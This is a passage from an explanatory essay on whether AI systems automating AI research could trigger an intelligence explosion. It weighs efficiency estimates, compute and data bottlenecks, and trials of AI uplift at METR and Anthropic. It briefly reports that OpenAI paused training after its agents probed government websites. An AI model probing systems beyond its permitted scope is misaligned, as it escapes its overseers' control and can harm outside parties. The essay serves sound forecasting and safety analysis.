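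These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Ho's figure of 3 and both of Gundlach's are for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Whitfill's 3.5 and Ho's 10 cover everything that goes into making a model, including later training. Much of the recent progress could have come from that later training, but this would not explain why the two estimates of the whole process differ almost threefold. Part of the reason may be poor data. Calculating efficiency requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and those figures are uncertain for models released since 2024. If a researcher overestimates a new model's compute, its algorithms will look less efficient than they are.

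Even for a small model that anyone can train, the rate of progress depends on what people count. METR (2026) reports two estimates of progress since 2019 in training a model as good as GPT-2. Whitfill's estimate matches the 700-fold fall in training time mentioned earlier, and includes savings from running calculations faster on the same chip. Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold, or 1.9 times a year. If only the number of calculations is counted, both estimates are 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

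Research effort is no easier to measure. In principle, its growth is an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI systems that do research, weighted by what a company spends on each. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but these figures include many people who are not researchers. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI seems to have used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. Nobody has published figures on how much compute goes to AI systems doing research, although growth in that input is supposed to drive the explosion.

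Suppose that research effort has tripled every year, roughly in line with these figures. The return to research is then 0.4 if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, 0.8 if it grows 2.5-fold, 1 if it grows 3-fold, 1.1 if it grows 3.5-fold, and 2.1 if it grows 10-fold. The choice of efficiency estimate therefore determines whether the calculation implies that self-improvement would fizzle out or take off. The calculation also uses simple division, which was wrong by a factor of three for chess.

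### What each step costs

In autumn 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with the money spent on research. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, they show that progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

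The rising cost is evidence against the premise Good's argument depends on, that each improvement is no harder to find than the last, but it doesn't show that the return to research is below 1. If the return for AI were 1.44, the best estimate for computer vision, each doubling of efficiency would still take about 60 per cent more effort than the previous one. A chart of spending against progress would show costs rising steadily, even though automated research on the same chips would accelerate.

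Spending on AI research also pays for things other than the search for ideas. The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Much of that increase presumably occurred because companies chose to train larger models, which would cost more even if algorithmic ideas were as easy to find as ever.

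The cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a model has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch's Luke Emberson and David Roodman. A capability's cost drops by about 66 per cent a quarter when the capability is new and by about 32 per cent a quarter after two years. This could mean that engineers find the easy savings first. But Emberson and Roodman suggest that a new capability may also sell at a high price until competitors catch up, so the slowdown is not a reliable measure of how hard the savings are to find.

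### The apple-picking model

A single number for efficiency treats a clever new method and a minor adjustment as the same kind of progress, so long as they save the same amount of compute. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, separate the two. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can find apples at any height, while an AI agent works faster and more cheaply but can only reach the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

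share of apples left = h × e^(−human search − agent search) + (1−h) × e^(−human search)

Each "search" term is the money spent on searching multiplied by how quickly that spending produces improvements. Agents appear only in the first part of the equation, so spending on them does not affect the improvements that are harder to find.

Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, search five times as fast as people. The cheapest plan is to run the agents until they have picked five-sixths of the apples they can reach, which is half of all the apples on the tree. That costs about half as much as having people pick the same number. By then the low apples are so sparse that people, who can search the whole tree, find more for the same money, so progress continues at the old human rate. The company has made a one-time jump but has not permanently accelerated. It makes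 another jump when a better model has a longer reach.

This differs from the models in the previous section, in which AI either makes every researcher faster or replaces researchers altogether. It also changes how to interpret measurements of what AI agents can do. As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. But running the agent twice does not produce twice the improvement, because the first run has already found most of the improvements that the second could find.

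The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has produced both easy and difficult improvements. Contestants try to train a small language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, classified every record by how original its idea was.

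Most of the gain came from fairly ordinary work, such as adopting a newly released software library, which brought a 30 per cent speed-up. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, while deep ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Among the first 20 records, the only newly invented idea was Muon, a method for adjusting the model during training. It cut training time by 21 per cent and was later used to train much larger models. A third of the later records came from new inventions, perhaps because contestants had already used most of the existing ideas they could borrow.

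Progress also slowed. By November 2024, six months into the contest, the time had fallen to 7.2 minutes, about a sixth of the starting time. The next fivefold improvement took 16 months. We would expect this slowdown if people found the easy improvements first, but nobody recorded how much effort went into each period, so we can't use the contest to estimate the return to research effort.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, and METR rated none of the four as deep. However, one agent discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR cautions that the four closely resemble recent human records, and that nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. The four records fit the apple-picking model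 but are too few to confirm it.

Other trials support this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small training program that he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together shortened the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said that the improvements were real but not ground-breaking. The AI company Prime Intellect used agents to carry out about 10,000 runs on another version of the NanoGPT contest. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. In July, METR (2026) warned that published accounts of AI contributions to research lean towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

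The apple-picking model allows for an explosion. Agents would no longer need people if each generation's improvements extended the agents' reach by more than the previous generation's did. In Cunningham and Shetty's terms, each doubling of the agents' time horizon must help them find enough improvements to more than double their successors' horizon. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives human researchers, who may find improvements faster with it.

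Evidence of what the agents can do also goes out of date quickly. To illustrate their limits, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI was good at solving the easiest of many unsolved problems. By the autumn, Noahpinion reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could cite AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects the same leap in AI research, because AI systems improve rapidly wherever they can check their answers and practise thousands of times.

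Improvements may become harder to find in only part of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find improvements more easily in prompts and in the software around a model than in pretraining, where ideas are expensive to test.

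## Could a shortage of compute, data or human judgement stop the acceleration?

Testing a new training method takes chips, and a million AI researchers would add to the demand for chips without adding to the supply. The rule that fully automated research accelerates when the return to research exceeds 1 leaves this out, because it measures research effort only by the number of researchers. Research also needs compute for experiments, data to train on, and judgement about which problems are worth working on. If AI makes thinking plentiful but one of these stays scarce, whether research keeps accelerating depends on how well thinking can replace the scarce input.

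### A thousand times more thinking

Suppose research needs thinking and experiments in equal shares, the compute for experiments stays fixed, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking by a thousand.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments, a company that spends its money efficiently raises its ratio of thinking to experiments by σ per cent. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With T for thinking and E for experiments, both starting at 1, the standard formula is:

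research output = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/T + 1/E). Increasing thinking (T) from 1 to 1,000 while E stays at 1 then raises output from 1 to 2 / 1.001, or just under 2, and no amount of extra thinking can raise it above 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × E, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, and the same increase in thinking raises output about 32-fold.

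| σ | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That speed-up would be large, but it would not be self-sustaining. Near the 30-fold limit, research effort stops growing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

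Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what explosive growth requires when AI can replace human researchers and compute stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the return to research must exceed 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by thinking's share of research must exceed 1. With equal shares, the return would have to be above 2.
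- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as efficiency grows (β must be negative).

They find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI.

### What AI companies buy

Companies' purchases give some indication of σ, because compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute behind each company's models. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of compute is not a major obstacle.

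They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the most advanced models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

The same purchases lead to opposite answers because, relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

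Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right, and they regard their data as unreliable. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Their estimates would not change if the true fraction was different but constant, but if it varied, the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong", because they have in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

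The more optimistic estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when the researchers used another method. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

The assumption of a third comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, the reported figures were $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and it is not entirely clear what the split means. Epoch AI therefore estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. By that estimate, final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on research and development compute in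 2024, and experiments took most of the rest. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6 and 12.3 per cent.

These shares show that developers think experiments are worth a lot of money, but we cannot infer from the shares how well AI researchers could manage without more experiments.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill nevertheless use spending to estimate how much a shortage would matter if σ were 1. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and researchers for the rest. Multiplying the number of researchers would then increase only a third of the research input, so the return to research would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. All of their estimates of that return are below 3, as is the 2.1 calculated earlier from the fastest estimate of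 algorithmic progress.

Ho and Whitfill think that statistics on past spending have little more to offer, and they propose three kinds of experiment:

- Give researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and see how much the size affects what they discover.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
- Train models with old and new data, and with old and new algorithms, to see which made the difference.

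Whitfill and Wu admit that a test at the frontier would need a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. They also planned randomised trials to measure σ. Researchers have run small versions of the other two experiments.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where past efficiency gains came from. Ho's 2024 study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Most of the innovations individually made training less than twice as efficient. Together they made it 7.9 times more efficient, rather than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the gains overlapped.

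Unlike the other innovations, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage that grew with scale. It began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times.

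A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data contributed another 3.7 times at that scale, and everything else contributed 2.6 times. Multiplied together with the transformer's contribution, these make a total gain of about 3,360 times. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and the new rule, both of which help more when a company uses more compute.

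Much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore have been a few that became more valuable as companies built bigger models. Even if nobody had found anything after the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. In an example by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger models gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

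If training compute stopped growing, these gains would stop too. The returns in the previous section may therefore be too high, because the progress attributed to researchers came partly from larger training runs. Forethought considers a case in which algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve the estimated return to research, for example from 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone.

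A shortage of compute would also make good new ideas harder to recognise. A method that works very well at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, in which University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances, found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Conversely, many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5.

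But the evidence for this comes mostly from very small models. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their estimates for 2023 extend the LSTM trend to about 100,000 times more compute than they tested. They also left out the later stages of training, which have become much more important since 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which dependence on scale cannot easily explain.

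That essay concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible. He estimates about a 15 per cent chance that efficiency would improve roughly 100,000-fold in a year.

### Getting more from each experiment

The most obvious way to save compute is to run smaller experiments, which researchers already do. If they can tell from a training run a thousandth of the full size how a method will perform at full size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones makes research faster without changing σ. AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions to overcome the shortage permanently.

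AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully than people, who have limited time to think about each test and often find it easier to run another one. A company with a thousand times more thinking available could examine every design beforehand, discard most of them and get more information from the rest. This is the best reason to expect σ to be higher than past spending suggests, because no company has ever had so much thinking per experiment. Extra thinking still won't help when the only way to find out whether an idea works is to train a large model.

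More efficient algorithms don't necessarily let a company run more of the experiments it needs. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of capability, the company can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. But it can also train a more capable model with the same compute as before, and the experiments that matter for that model are larger. If it keeps the same split of compute between experiments and final training, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

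AI could instead look for methods that greatly improve models without more training compute. Epoch AI suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. People's failure to find them so far is reasonable evidence that they are hard for people to find, but weaker evidence that they would be hard for much more capable systems.

### Better algorithms or better data?

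Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Meta's model Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has an almost identical design but performs far better. He credits Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and includes huge numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

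Millidge admits that he relies on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new designs on old and new data and comparing the results. Dwarkesh Patel and Han published a similar test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, in September 2026. They combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. The 2025 data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

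This supports Millidge's view for small models, but Patel and Han give reasons why it may not apply to large ones. A small model has little capacity, so bad data harms its performance more. Many design improvements were also made to keep enormous training runs from breaking down, and a small experiment cannot show their value. Patel and Han's 2025 model and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, about half of Ho's older estimate, so they probably missed much of the improvement. Their study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains of the last two years.

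Ho's 2024 study attributes most algorithmic progress to methods that get more out of a given amount of data, and Cunningham and colleagues report this as an argument that data will not become a bottleneck. Ho himself now calls it "pretty weak evidence", because the margins of error were very wide and small changes to the calculation could reverse the result. He also thinks it fits Millidge's view. When a model learns more from the same number of words, either the learning method or the quality of the text may have improved.

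### Can AI make its own data?

If better data is behind most of the progress, the feedback loop depends on where further improvements in data come from. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and improving the selection can help only up to a point. But people test a filter for selecting pages by training models on the filtered text and measuring the results, and AI could do this too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt therefore thinks automated research might speed up this kind of progress a lot.

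Once AI surpasses the best human experts, companies cannot collect better data from people, so AI will have to produce it. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it. An AI system can spend a long time on a problem and save its best solution as an example for its successor. It can also build practice environments, where a program checks each attempt and rewards success. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so an environment can teach a model to do things its designer cannot.

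Forethought argues that a lack of human data would slow every later step by the same proportion. Suppose that successive generations would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of data makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates because each generation takes half as long as the one before.

This holds only if the extra difficulty stays constant. If good data gets harder to make as AI moves further beyond human ability, the percentage delay grows with each step, which could cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives no measurements to rule this out, but it observes that training data in many areas is already close to the level of the best experts and that progress there may not have slowed.

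Today's models understand transformers well because people have written a vast number of explanations, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a replacement, the only material about it will be what AI writes. Since current models need far more examples than people do, they might be worse at working with their own inventions than with ours. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and thinks companies could deal with it by generating examples or finding methods that learn from less. It would be surprised if all these data problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion.

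Outside AI research, AI developers often don't own the data they need. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation could record about 300 years of work experience in four months. But a company whose advantage lies in its private records has good reason not to share them with an AI developer that also serves its competitors. Forethought expects companies to agree to exclusive arrangements, in which the developer uses a company's records to train a model that only that company can use. Each company would then have to teach the model separately, so capabilities would spread through the economy more slowly than they grew inside the laboratory.

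### Human judgement

A shortage of data may matter most before AI takes over the research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but there are few records of a researcher deciding which of 20 ideas to drop. Forethought thinks developers may have to record their researchers' screens, or build practice environments for most parts of the job, if skills learned on one kind of task continue to transfer poorly to others. It considers a significant delay plausible.

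Researchers call this kind of judgement "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of it as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research tasks as complements, with the share that only people can do shrinking as technology improves. By Amdahl's law, each halving of that share doubles the most that AI can speed up the whole project, so a shortage of human judgement need not stop the acceleration if the share shrinks quickly enough. The model excludes shortages of compute for training and experiments by design, so its results cover only whether AI can replace human thinking.

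Shortages of compute and good judgement make each other worse. A thousand agents with poor judgement would waste scarce compute testing bad ideas, whereas excellent judgement would reduce the number of experiments needed. A company could have very capable AI programmers and still be short of compute because neither people nor AI systems were choosing experiments well.

### Time, factories and money

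Even a company with enough compute has to wait for its experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* names two major obstacles, the fixed amount of compute for experiments and the time needed to train a new model, which can be months. Suppose each generation of models takes nine months of research and three months of training. If the research became instantaneous, new generations would arrive four times as often, but extra thinking could not make them arrive any sooner because each would still need three months of training.

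The company could cut training to about three weeks, but the same chips would then do only a quarter of the computation. If algorithms had become four times more efficient in the meantime, the new model would only match one trained for three months with the old algorithms, because the company would have used the whole efficiency gain to shorten training.

More chips would help with most of these problems, but the supply of chips cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI chips took up perhaps 15 per cent of chip factories' capacity. Even if the factories made nothing else, their output of AI chips could double fewer than three times before manufacturers needed more factories, though better chips would also add compute. Redwood Research expected growth in compute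 to slow by around 2029 because of limits on factories or investment, and thought that AI progress might slow two or three years later.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's exponential growth rate halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's projections of its own spending up to 2030. The predicted delays are longest for long tasks and high reliability, because models would reach those milestones later, when compute is growing more slowly. The rule would overestimate the delays if AI's help with research made up for some of the missing compute, as people who expect an intelligence explosion think it would.

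Cunningham and colleagues add that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy could also limit compute. If spending on AI more than doubles every year while the economy grows by a few per cent, the growth in spending must eventually slow unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Reinvesting revenue from better models can relieve a shortage of chips only if customers pay enough for those models, and only after somebody has built the factories and power stations.

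### Deliberate limits

Developers can also decide to stop. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

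Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. A cancelled data centre would probably delay a developer for longer than a two-week pause would, since the company would have to find another site and start building again.

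## How much does AI speed up the work of AI researchers?

Measuring uplift requires knowing how much the same researcher would have done in the same time without AI, which nobody can observe directly. A randomised trial comes closest. It randomly selects which tasks people do with AI, so the tasks done with and without it should otherwise be alike. In surveys, people have to imagine the comparison. Many figures that AI companies publish, such as the share of code a model writes, involve no comparison.

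### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

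The slowdown is poor evidence about today's AI, since the best models of early 2025 could only manage tasks of an hour or two. The gap between how much people thought AI helped them and its measured effect matters more, because most later figures rely on people's own estimates. As far as METR knows, no other study has both asked people how much AI helps them and measured the effect on those same people in an experiment.

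METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

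METR doesn't trust these numbers, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another did none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

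If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, METR's trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to 1 hour and the other seven to 9 hours. AI then saves 34 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 7 hours out of 70, or 10 per cent.

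METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence for the size of the increase. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the context.

### Faster work and more valuable work

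People who estimate their own uplift usually give much higher figures, often because they are thinking of speed. For example, someone might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. If the other 36 hours go as usual, they have done 156 hours' worth of work in 40, a speed-up of 3.9. But nobody would have spent three weeks on that website without AI, so the week may be hardly more valuable than a week without AI.

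METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR thinks value gains this large are possible but suspects that people exaggerate. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may have unusual views on AI.

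METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 work transcripts rather than people's memories. The transcripts came from seven members of METR's technical staff, who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had actually spent. In its *Notes*, METR describes this method as a way to find an upper bound on the savings. The method covers only tasks that people chose to give the agent, and it would count the website above as a saving of 116 hours.

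### What eight times as much code implies

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's release in February 2025. This figure covers only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

These shares don't measure how much faster engineers work. An engineer who lets Claude write all the code but spends as long checking it as they would have spent writing it has saved no time. One guess, in a post published by Redwood Research, is that even a 90 per cent share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

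In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

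Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that so much extra code probably means that researchers get more than twice as much done. He treats coding and everything else a researcher does as two inputs to research, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. In the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), the result is:

uplift = M^β

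M is how many times more code researchers produce, and β here is the share of their time they spent coding before they had AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
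|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and more time on other work. They can produce eight times as much code in that time only if AI has made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. In the bottom row, code replaces other work easily, so researchers code for most of the day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour yields the same amount of code. The uplifts are similar partly by coincidence, because the effects of σ almost cancel out when output rises about e² (7.4) times, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold figure.

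The share of time spent coding makes a much bigger difference. With the same formula, the uplift would be 1.9 if researchers used to code for 30 per cent of their time, and 4.3 if they used to code for 70 per cent. It would exceed 2 only if coding took up more than a third of the job. Kwa chose half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

Eight times as many lines may also be much less than eight times as much useful code. Kwa considers several corrections:

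- AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.
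- Researchers may write code that does little for their research because it has become easy or fun.

If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa has concluded too much from one number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it is nearly worthless, Rush says, the true increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement with data on what its researchers' code is for and how they spend their time.

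### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was 4 times as much. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

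Taken literally, a fourfold uplift is an extraordinary claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) gives one straightforward interpretation, which is that Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but each did four hours of work in every hour. It says that an uplift this large would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

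Staff estimates have since tripled. In October 2026, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figure comes partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn, considers the polls very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People answered with little effort, and the company speeds up by less than an individual does.

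METR had earlier criticised a different survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not fully automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which covered everything from no chance to just under 50 per cent. The survey's title also named the safety threshold at stake, and Anthropic questioned five people again after they gave other answers. METR's summary of the review adds that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

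These flaws would mostly make the model look less capable than it was, whereas questions about time saved tend to make AI look more useful than it is. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, but based this on other evidence. METR suggests that companies ask about the value of work instead of its speed, and direct the questions to managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more accurately than the workers.

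### Giving the model part of the job

A company can give models and people the same task instead of asking for opinions. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

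The 52 measures the program's speed, not how much more researchers get done with Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that the number depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was and that real training runs have not sped up by as much. The test has a fixed goal and a quick way to check progress, and under the apple-picking model we would expect agents to do best on tasks like that.

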